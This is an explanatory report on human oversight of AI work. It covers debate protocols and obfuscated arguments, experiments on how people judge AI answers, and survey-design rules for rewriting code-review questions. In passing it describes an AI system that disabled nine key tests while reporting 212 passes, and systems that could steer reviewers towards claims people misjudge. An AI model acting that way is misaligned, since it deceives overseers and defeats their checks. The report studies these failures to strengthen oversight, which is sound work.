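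The price is that Bob can use the same probabilities against a true claim. If the number really is prime, and Alice offers the same 100 ranges, he is again off by only one point on each. The protocol can't tell the two cases apart, so it rejects both. To win, an honest Alice needs a decomposition in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims cannot flip the root answer. The paper calls a decomposition ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

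Pr(the root answer is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

This must hold for every ε and any correlation between the errors. If all favourable answers count equally, ρ is the number of favourable answers divided by the number that must change to flip the result.

| Rule for combining the answers | Changes needed to flip the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 must be favourable | 1 of 100 | 100 |
| All five must be favourable | 1 of 5 | 5 |
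| Majority of 99, with 50 in favour | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| Majority of 99, with 66 in favour | 17 of 66 | about 4 |

Allowing for correlation makes this a demanding standard. If reviewers are wrong about each of the 66 favourable answers 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, they will almost never get 17 wrong at once. But if their errors always come in groups of 17, the majority could be wrong nearly 20% of the time. The original 2025 version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by limiting how much the probability of each answer can change on its own.

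According to the paper, instability reduces usefulness but not safety. An honest Bob can still beat false arguments on average, but some true claims fail because nobody can find a stable way to split them. At the shop, this would mean blocking some good code.

Errors can still grow under stability, but only up to a limit. With three levels of subclaims and a ρ of 4 at each, the root error can be up to 4³, or 64, times the leaf error. Reviewers who are wrong on 1% of leaves could, in the worst case, produce a wrong root answer 64% of the time. To guarantee a root error below 5%, they would have to be wrong on fewer than 0.08% of leaves.

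Li and colleagues use the same condition in a simpler protocol that gives the debaters less freedom to steer the debate. Bob can win outright by showing that Alice's decomposition is too sensitive. Otherwise, he draws one of her subclaims at random, with probabilities calculated from the rule for combining them. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her when fewer than half do, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. A random draw then finds a false claim about a quarter of the time. Over three levels, the chance falls to about 1 in 64, so it takes about 190 debates to catch her with 95% probability.

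Each of those debates ends with a question to a person. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of true leaves, and one rejection is enough to convict Alice, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least once in 190 debates. Li and colleagues' proofs assume that the human answers are correct, so they don't cover this problem. The proofs do show that no protocol can work with substantially fewer debates if its only information about people is their answers.

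Barnes was impressed by the theory in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) but wrote that the paper should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions repeatedly. That seems right, because the way the protocol blocks obfuscated arguments also excludes true claims that have no stable decomposition, and nobody knows how many important claims have one.

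### How people judge when an AI system makes the case

None of these protocols helps much if people believe whatever a capable system tells them. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 British freelancers and 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right most of the time but not always. Half the participants also got six questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking that answer. Everyone then spent about twenty minutes researching online.

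The suggested questions did not significantly change accuracy. Participants who had them got 73% of answers right, and those without them got 74%. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. Where GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. GPT-4 had no incentive to mislead anyone, so a system that gained from people's mistakes might well suggest worse questions.

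After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict them. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency of people to look for and favour information that fits what they already believe. The research was still of some use, because people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong.

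Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who consulted a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who talked with the model longer were right less often. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that works less well as models surpass people in knowledge.

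Reading arguments for both answers seems to help people somewhat. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, participants who discussed questions with a language model were right 69% of the time, while those who had also read arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. The model alone scored 75%. According to Recchia and colleagues, the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones where oversight matters.

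Full debates have had more encouraging results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read in full. When the debaters were people, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. With AI debaters and advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate had no clear advantage. The AI debaters quoted much less useful evidence from the story than people did, and the AI advisers were less convincing than human advisers when they argued for a wrong answer.

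The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 answers correct) to 57.6% (53 of 92). The improvement was statistically significant, but with so few judges, the final accuracy could still be no better than guessing. Among other participants, who questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

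When groups of judges voted after the debate, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate as a group did not raise it further. Judgments made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total, so a company that relied on them alone would need another way to settle the rest.

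People's verdicts can depend on how a case is presented as well as on its content. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 participants in which biased presentation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

The debaters on mirror life and similar topics argued for statements the researchers had written and assigned. The paper notes that its results therefore concern average claims, not the worst ones a debater could reach. A system trained to win could look for claims that people misjudge, as in the timing questions example. The 57.6% therefore estimates how well people judge claims that were not chosen because people misjudge them.

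## How to phrase and arrange leaf questions

Many of the errors described so far depend on the form of a question, which its writer can change. The table lists eight rules that follow from the research, with the effect each one counters. Researchers have tested few of these rules on judgments of AI work. AISI says it knows of no earlier experiments with people on how small changes in the input affect oversight protocols.

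| Rule | Effect it counters | Evidence | Tested in AI oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only where people can check a part by itself | Parts as hard to judge as the whole | Strong for very large, unfamiliar numbers, mixed elsewhere | Yes, with gains on programs and losses on deception |
| Ask about one proposition at a time | Double-barrelled questions | Mostly logic | No |
| Name the alternative | Agreement regardless of content | Good in surveys, with exceptions | Partly; no help when an AI system wrote the alternatives |
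| Describe both sides in equal detail | Unpacking and subadditivity | Strong for separate judgments that should add up, weak for single lists | No |
| End a list with "other" and give examples | Underuse of "other" | Strong for the underuse, weak for the examples | No |
| Supply the context that fixes the meaning | Lost referents, conditions and purpose | Moderate | Partly |
| Accept "cannot tell" and "badly posed" | Forced guesses | Conflicting | No |
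| Give leaves to different people, or shuffle their order | Order effects, and one belief colouring several answers | Moderate | Order only, on labels for training |

### When to split at all

Splitting a question is worth trying when a reviewer can settle a part by running it, looking it up or reading a few lines. Questions about what the work is for, or how its pieces fit together, are better left whole. How reliable the answers to the parts must be depends on the rule that combines them. If the rule needs every answer to be right, ten answers that are each 95% reliable can give a worse verdict than one holistic judgment that is right 70% of the time.

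People are bad at guessing which split will help, so the company should run a pilot comparing the root question with the leaf questions on old code changes whose faults are now known. If the leaf questions don't produce more accurate judgments, it should keep the root question.

Experiments on model judges cannot replace this pilot, because they don't show what people would do. Their results also conflict. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that models detected errors in the work of research agents more accurately when they judged single steps or passages than when they judged the whole, but other experiments found the opposite. In education, Sadler argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that breaking a grade into preset criteria leaves out some of the judgment's complexity and can distort the result.

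### Wording the question

A leaf question should contain one proposition and specify what the answer would be if that proposition were false. "The new code is easy to undo: agree or disagree?" meets neither requirement well, because a reviewer who tends to agree with statements will agree with this one. Saris, Revilla and colleagues compared agree/disagree scales with scales whose answers fit the question (here, "very easy" to "very hard") in representative surveys with random assignment. The agree/disagree answers had much lower quality.

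A smaller experiment, however, had mixed results. The University of Wisconsin Survey Center gave 64 people a scale about trust in medical researchers, written either as specific questions or as agree/disagree statements. The specific questions seemed to make people think harder, but the agree/disagree version was more reliable, and neither version was more valid. Reliability is weak evidence here because someone who agrees with every statement also answers consistently.

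For yes/no questions, *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) recommends pairing a claim with its opposite and asking which is more likely to be true. For example, "Does the filter run before the text is saved?" would become "Which is true: the filter runs before every save, or at least one save happens without it?"

The company should write the alternatives itself and leave out arguments for them, because a language model's proposals can make people less accurate when the model is wrong. In a part of the experiment by Shi and colleagues that did not use subtasks, the language model Claude Sonnet proposed three answers to each question with a short argument for each, and people chose the final answer. On questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, people's accuracy was 20.6% with the proposals and 36.7% without them. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong and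 another proposal was right, people seldom picked the right one, even though they saw the proposals in random order and didn't know which was the favourite. On deceptive messages, they picked it 11% of the time.

A question should describe both alternatives in the same level of detail. If the form lists four ways the login page could fail but describes success only as "it works", the list may raise or lower the judged probability of failure, depending on the examples. A list of causes should end with "another cause, such as...", because even experienced mechanics underestimated a category labelled only "all other problems". The examples should be common faults that reviewers tend to forget. This advice is an inference from research on car faults, diagnoses and pets.

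### Context, doubt and the choice of reviewers

Each leaf question should state what its terms refer to, which conditions apply and how the answer will be used. But the more reviewers read of the AI system's own account, the more it can sway their judgment. Kern and colleagues expect the same problem when annotators review labels that a language model has already filled in.

Forensic science has a procedure for this called "linear sequential unmasking", as described by Malin, who wrote a master's thesis on inconsistent judgments in charity evaluation. Examiners analyse the evidence with as little background as possible and record their conclusion and their confidence. They see information that might bias them only after that, and the procedure limits how far they may revise the conclusion. A reviewer at the shop could answer the database question from the code alone, then read the AI system's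 explanation and record any change to the answer and the reason for it.

Studies disagree on whether to offer a "don't know" option. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002) found in nine household survey experiments that people with the least education were the most likely to choose such options. The researchers advise against offering the option explicitly, arguing that it lets people avoid thinking, and many survey organisations follow this advice. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) supports offering one. Its 480 annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit that an image might show, and it cites earlier work in which "unsure" did not encourage low effort and identified images that were also hard for models.

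The household surveys asked about attitudes, and most people can find some attitude if pressed, but a reviewer who lacks the file that settles a question can only guess. It therefore seems right to offer "cannot tell" on leaf questions, provided that choosing it takes about as much effort as answering. The form can require that effort by asking what the reviewer would need to see. "Badly posed" is for questions with a false assumption, such as "Does the filter run before the save?" when the code saves the text twice. The company should send both kinds of answer to someone else instead of dropping them, because otherwise the labels on the hardest questions will come only from the people who felt sure.

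Using a different reviewer for each leaf stops one false belief from affecting all the answers. It can also improve ratings that depend on comparison, because each reviewer sees more items to compare. *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* (Wang, Baharav and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which 200 online workers judged which fifth of a pool of 1,000 applicants various scores belonged to. Workers who saw 20 scores were off by 0.84 fifths on average, compared with 1.14 for those who saw five. Similarly, someone who rates the readability of 200 code changes learns what ordinary code looks like. This should matter less for the database question, which doesn't depend on other changes.

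The drawback of splitting the questions among reviewers is that a bad reviewer affects more of the work. Suppose one reviewer in five is so strict that they reject everything, and a change needs five favourable answers. Strict reviewers block 20% of safe changes if one person answers all five questions, but 67% if five people answer one each. However, Wang and colleagues found in a mathematical model that dividing the attributes among evaluators reduced the damage from biased ones under a wide range of conditions, though not all.

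Few organisations separate criteria like this. None of the charity evaluators in Malin's survey did, and the people Malin interviewed thought it impractical, partly because of staff shortages. One person can instead answer all the questions in random order, which takes fewer staff. Order still affects the answers, but the error becomes random rather than systematic and averages out over many changes.

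### The code-merge questions, rewritten

The five original questions about the shop's login page break several of these rules.

| Original leaf | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| Does the change do what its description states? | For each promise in the description: does it happen when you run the page, or does it fail? Does the change do only what the description lists, or also something else, such as writing data to a file or contacting another service? |
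| Would the automated tests catch a mistake in the new lines? | Of 20 faults planted in the new lines, how many made a test fail? Did the change leave every existing test in force, or did it remove, weaken or switch off at least one? |
| Can text typed by a customer reach the database without passing a check? | For the login form, the search box, the password-reset page and any other entry point, such as an imported file: does the current filter process the text before every database call, or does at least one call receive it unfiltered? Give the line. |
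| Does any other part of the program rely on behaviour that the change removes? | Here is every place that calls the removed functions. For each: does it still work without them, or does it break? |
| Can the team restore the old version within ten minutes if something breaks? | How many minutes did the last rehearsal take, from the fault to the restored page? Can the old version still read all data saved by the new one, or is some of it unreadable? |

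The question about the description contained two claims, that the change does everything promised and that it does nothing else. Asking about the second separately gives reviewers a chance to notice the passwords in the log file, which none of the original questions covered.

In the question about tests, "a mistake" could mean any mistake or most mistakes, and either way reviewers had to predict what the tests would do. Planting faults and running the tests measures this directly. The new question about disabled tests covers the case of the AI system that reported 212 passes and switched off the nine tests that mattered.

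The database question now includes the entry points, the filter and both possible answers. Asking for the line makes the question hard to answer without opening the file. The form would also include the shop's settings and software versions, since the filter may work only with some of them.

To answer the question about other parts of the program, people had to show that something doesn't exist anywhere in a large program. A search tool can list the calls, and reviewers then make a small judgment about each one. The tool may miss indirect calls, so the form should let reviewers add any that the list omits.

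People estimating how long a restoration will take tend to forget the time needed to notice the fault, but a rehearsal record includes that time. The added question about saved data is meant to show whether this change would make the rehearsal a poor guide.

In the original list, "yes" was a favorable answer to three questions and an unfavorable answer to two, so a reviewer who tended to agree would have approved on some and objected on others merely out of that habit. Naming both outcomes in the question avoids this. Every question would also allow the answers "cannot tell" and "badly posed".

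The list has grown from five questions to eight, two of which are answered by a machine or a record. If people answer each of the other six correctly 95% of the time, they will wrongly block 26% of safe changes, up from 23% with five questions. The new wordings are worth using only if they make reviewers more accurate, and the company has to test them to find out.

### Checking the questions

The company can use cognitive interviews to test draft questions before anyone relies on the answers. A reviewer answers a question while thinking aloud. The interviewer then asks the reviewer to restate the question in their own words, and listens for signs that they misread it or were guessing. The company rewords the question and tests it on someone new.

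Interviewers who ask about a specific misreading can lead people to report one they never had. *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (Conrad, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of follow-up in a pretest of a health questionnaire. One question asked how important it is that people are judged by their own actions and not by their relatives'. Some participants were then asked whether they had been thinking mainly of judgments by strangers, a reading the researchers had chosen because it was unlikely. Others were asked an open question about who they had pictured doing the judging. Across 67 interviews, people confirmed the unlikely readings more than five times as often as people with open follow-ups volunteered them. Some difference is natural, since recognising an idea is easier than producing it. Still, "Which mistakes were you thinking of?" is a safer follow-up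 than "Were you thinking of spelling mistakes?"

An experienced questionnaire designer should also read the draft. *A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions* (Maitland, 2015) examined survey questions whose answers other researchers had checked against records. The problems that expert reviewers found accounted for 36% of the variation in accuracy between questions. Problems found in cognitive interviews accounted for 7%, and the two together accounted for 41%.

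Once the questions are in use, the company can compare wordings by randomly assigning half its reviews the packed question, "Can customer text reach the database unfiltered?", and the other half a version that lists the entry points. Detecting a ten-point difference reliably takes about 400 answers per wording, but all 800 can come from different code changes, because random assignment makes the two sets alike on average. If the longer version turns up more faults, an engineer should check a sample of them to see whether reviewers were missing real faults with the packed question or the list was prompting them to report false ones.

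The same design works for a question and its opposite. Suppose a share a of reviewers say yes to anything, the rest answer correctly, and the claim "The tests cover all the new code" is true of a share p of changes. Then the share who say yes to the claim is

a + (1 − a)p,

and the share who say no to its opposite, "The tests leave some new code uncovered", is (1 − a)p. The difference is a. If 76% say yes to the claim and 64% say no to the opposite, about 12% of reviewers are agreeing automatically, and the best estimate of p is 0.64/0.88, or 73%.

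Cruz and colleagues show how much this gap depends on who answers. Using true-or-false claims about political news, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", they found a gap of about 12 points on a cheap online panel, close to the 15 points in an earlier study on the same platform. On a better panel, the gap was 5 points. Attention checks did not fully solve the cheap panel's problems, so a company may gain more from careful recruitment than from adding these checks.

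The company can also check whether answers about the parts agree with answers about the whole. For probabilities or minutes, one group judges the parts, another judges the whole, and the company compares the totals. For yes/no questions, it looks for contradictions. If one panel says that no customer text reaches the database unfiltered, and another says that text from the search box does, at least one panel is wrong. Some contradictions will occur by chance. If reviewers raise a false alarm on 5% of entry points and a change has five entry points, about 23% of clean changes will get at least one false alarm. A contradiction rate well above what the company expects from such errors suggests that people interpret the question about the whole and the questions about the parts differently.

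These comparisons don't require knowing the right answer, so they can't measure accuracy unless the company mixes in items with known answers. It can take old changes that caused trouble, along with their repaired versions, and put both in the queue without telling the reviewers. The faulty versions show how often reviewers miss faults, and the repaired versions show how often they raise false alarms. If reviewers miss 8 of 100 faulty versions, the true miss rate for such faults is probably between 3% and 15%.

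Seeded faults may also help reviewers stay attentive. AISI points out that someone auditing AI systems may see work that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to keep paying attention. But if seeding improves attention, the miss rate is measured on reviewers who expect faults, and they may miss more when the seeding stops.

### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

Someone still has to turn the leaf answers into a decision. The Mediating Assessments Protocol gives separate judgments and an overall one a fixed place in that process. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, designed it for choices such as whether to buy a competitor. It has three main steps:

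1. Choose a handful of important attributes in advance.
2. Score each attribute on its own evidence, independently of the others.
3. Discuss the overall decision only when all the scores are on display, unless a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud turns up first.

When a board considers a takeover under *The Mediating Assessments Protocol* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein), each chapter of the report it receives ends with a score for how strongly the chapter's evidence favours the deal, regardless of how much the topic matters. The board reviews the chapters one by one and discusses the deal as a whole only after settling every score, so that an early impression doesn't influence later judgments. The paper also recommends that assessors compare a case with similar ones where possible. One venture capital firm, for example, asks whether a company's founder is in the same league as named founders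 it has met before.

The idea comes from job interviews. In 1956 Kahneman, then in the Israeli Army, found that interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' success poorly. He had interviewers score six attributes separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old overall ratings. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average predicted performance best.

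Dozens of later studies found that structured interviews lead to more accurate hiring decisions than unstructured ones. These studies are good evidence for structure, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from keeping the scores separate or delaying the verdict, because structured interviews usually standardise the questions and scales too. As evidence for the protocol itself, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony offer only the early impressions of the venture capital firm. Its members said the protocol saved time, and they cited several investments where they thought it had improved the decision. The evidence for using it in AI oversight therefore all comes from hiring.

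Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against fixed weights for the scores, partly because executives reject methods that leave no room for intuition. That reason concerns acceptance rather than accuracy, and research on hiring generally finds that formulas combine information more accurately than experts do. The army result suggests a compromise for the shop, in which a rule combines the leaf answers and includes an engineer's delayed verdict as one more input.

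The engineer should have the code as well as the answers to the leaf questions. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) found that language models comparing two answers gave worse evaluations when they had to base their final decision only on a record saved from an earlier stage. People may cope better with a summary, but it still can't include a fault that the questions didn't cover.

### Using the gap between whole and parts

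A delayed verdict is useful for making the decision but is a poor check on the leaf answers, because people who have just answered several specific questions tend to summarize those answers when they reach the general one. To check the leaf answers, the company needs an overall verdict from somebody who hasn't seen the leaf questions. If that verdict disagrees with the combined leaf answers, a third person looks at the change.

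Suppose 1,000 changes pass all the leaf questions, but 20 of them contain a fault that no question covers. A reviewer who reads each change as a whole notices 10 of these faults and also objects to 49 (5%) of the 980 sound changes. About five in six objections are wrong, so it would be a mistake to treat the overall verdict as ground truth. But rechecking the 59 changes the reviewer objected to would catch half of the faults the leaf questions missed, and each of those faults can become a new leaf question.

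If faults are rare and a change fails the leaf questions but the overall reader approves it, the cause is most often a false alarm on one leaf. Rechecking that leaf takes little effort. If the same leaf keeps causing such disagreements, its wording is probably the problem.

### More labels, and answers that are consistently wrong

Most of the extra labeling comes from the rewritten list, which needs six human answers per change instead of five, or 6,000 answers a month for 1,000 changes. Comparing wordings adds almost no labels, since reviewers answer the same number of questions. Twenty seeded changes add 120 answers, and overall verdicts on a tenth of the changes add 100, although each verdict takes longer than a leaf question. Together, these two checks increase the number of answers by less than 4%.

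One rehearsal could remove most of the bias in reviewers' estimates of the restoration time. Spending the same money on more answers to the same questions would often achieve less, because it doesn't reduce a bias that reviewers share.

The company can collect fewer labels by first asking the question that can fail the change on its own. If customer text reaches the database unfiltered, the change fails regardless of the other answers. However, if a reviewer wrongly answers yes, the review ends early and the company gets no training labels from the remaining questions.

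The more serious objection is that consistent answers can still be wrong. If two wordings of the same question get 76% and 64% favourable answers on comparable sets of changes, their error rates must add up to at least 12 percentage points, because they can't both match the true share. If both get 76%, the comparison can't be used to estimate how many answers are wrong. Reviewers who all wrongly believe that the shop's software still cleans customer text automatically will give matching answers to both wordings, and their answers about the parts will agree with their answers about the whole.

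A think-aloud interview might expose that belief if the interviewer knows about the last update. Seeded items will expose it only if somebody has already found that kind of fault. Old faults also come from code that people and earlier AI systems wrote, while a system in training may steer reviewers towards questions that rarely came up before. The company would have to keep drawing new seeds from the questions its reviewers currently get and pay experts to answer them.
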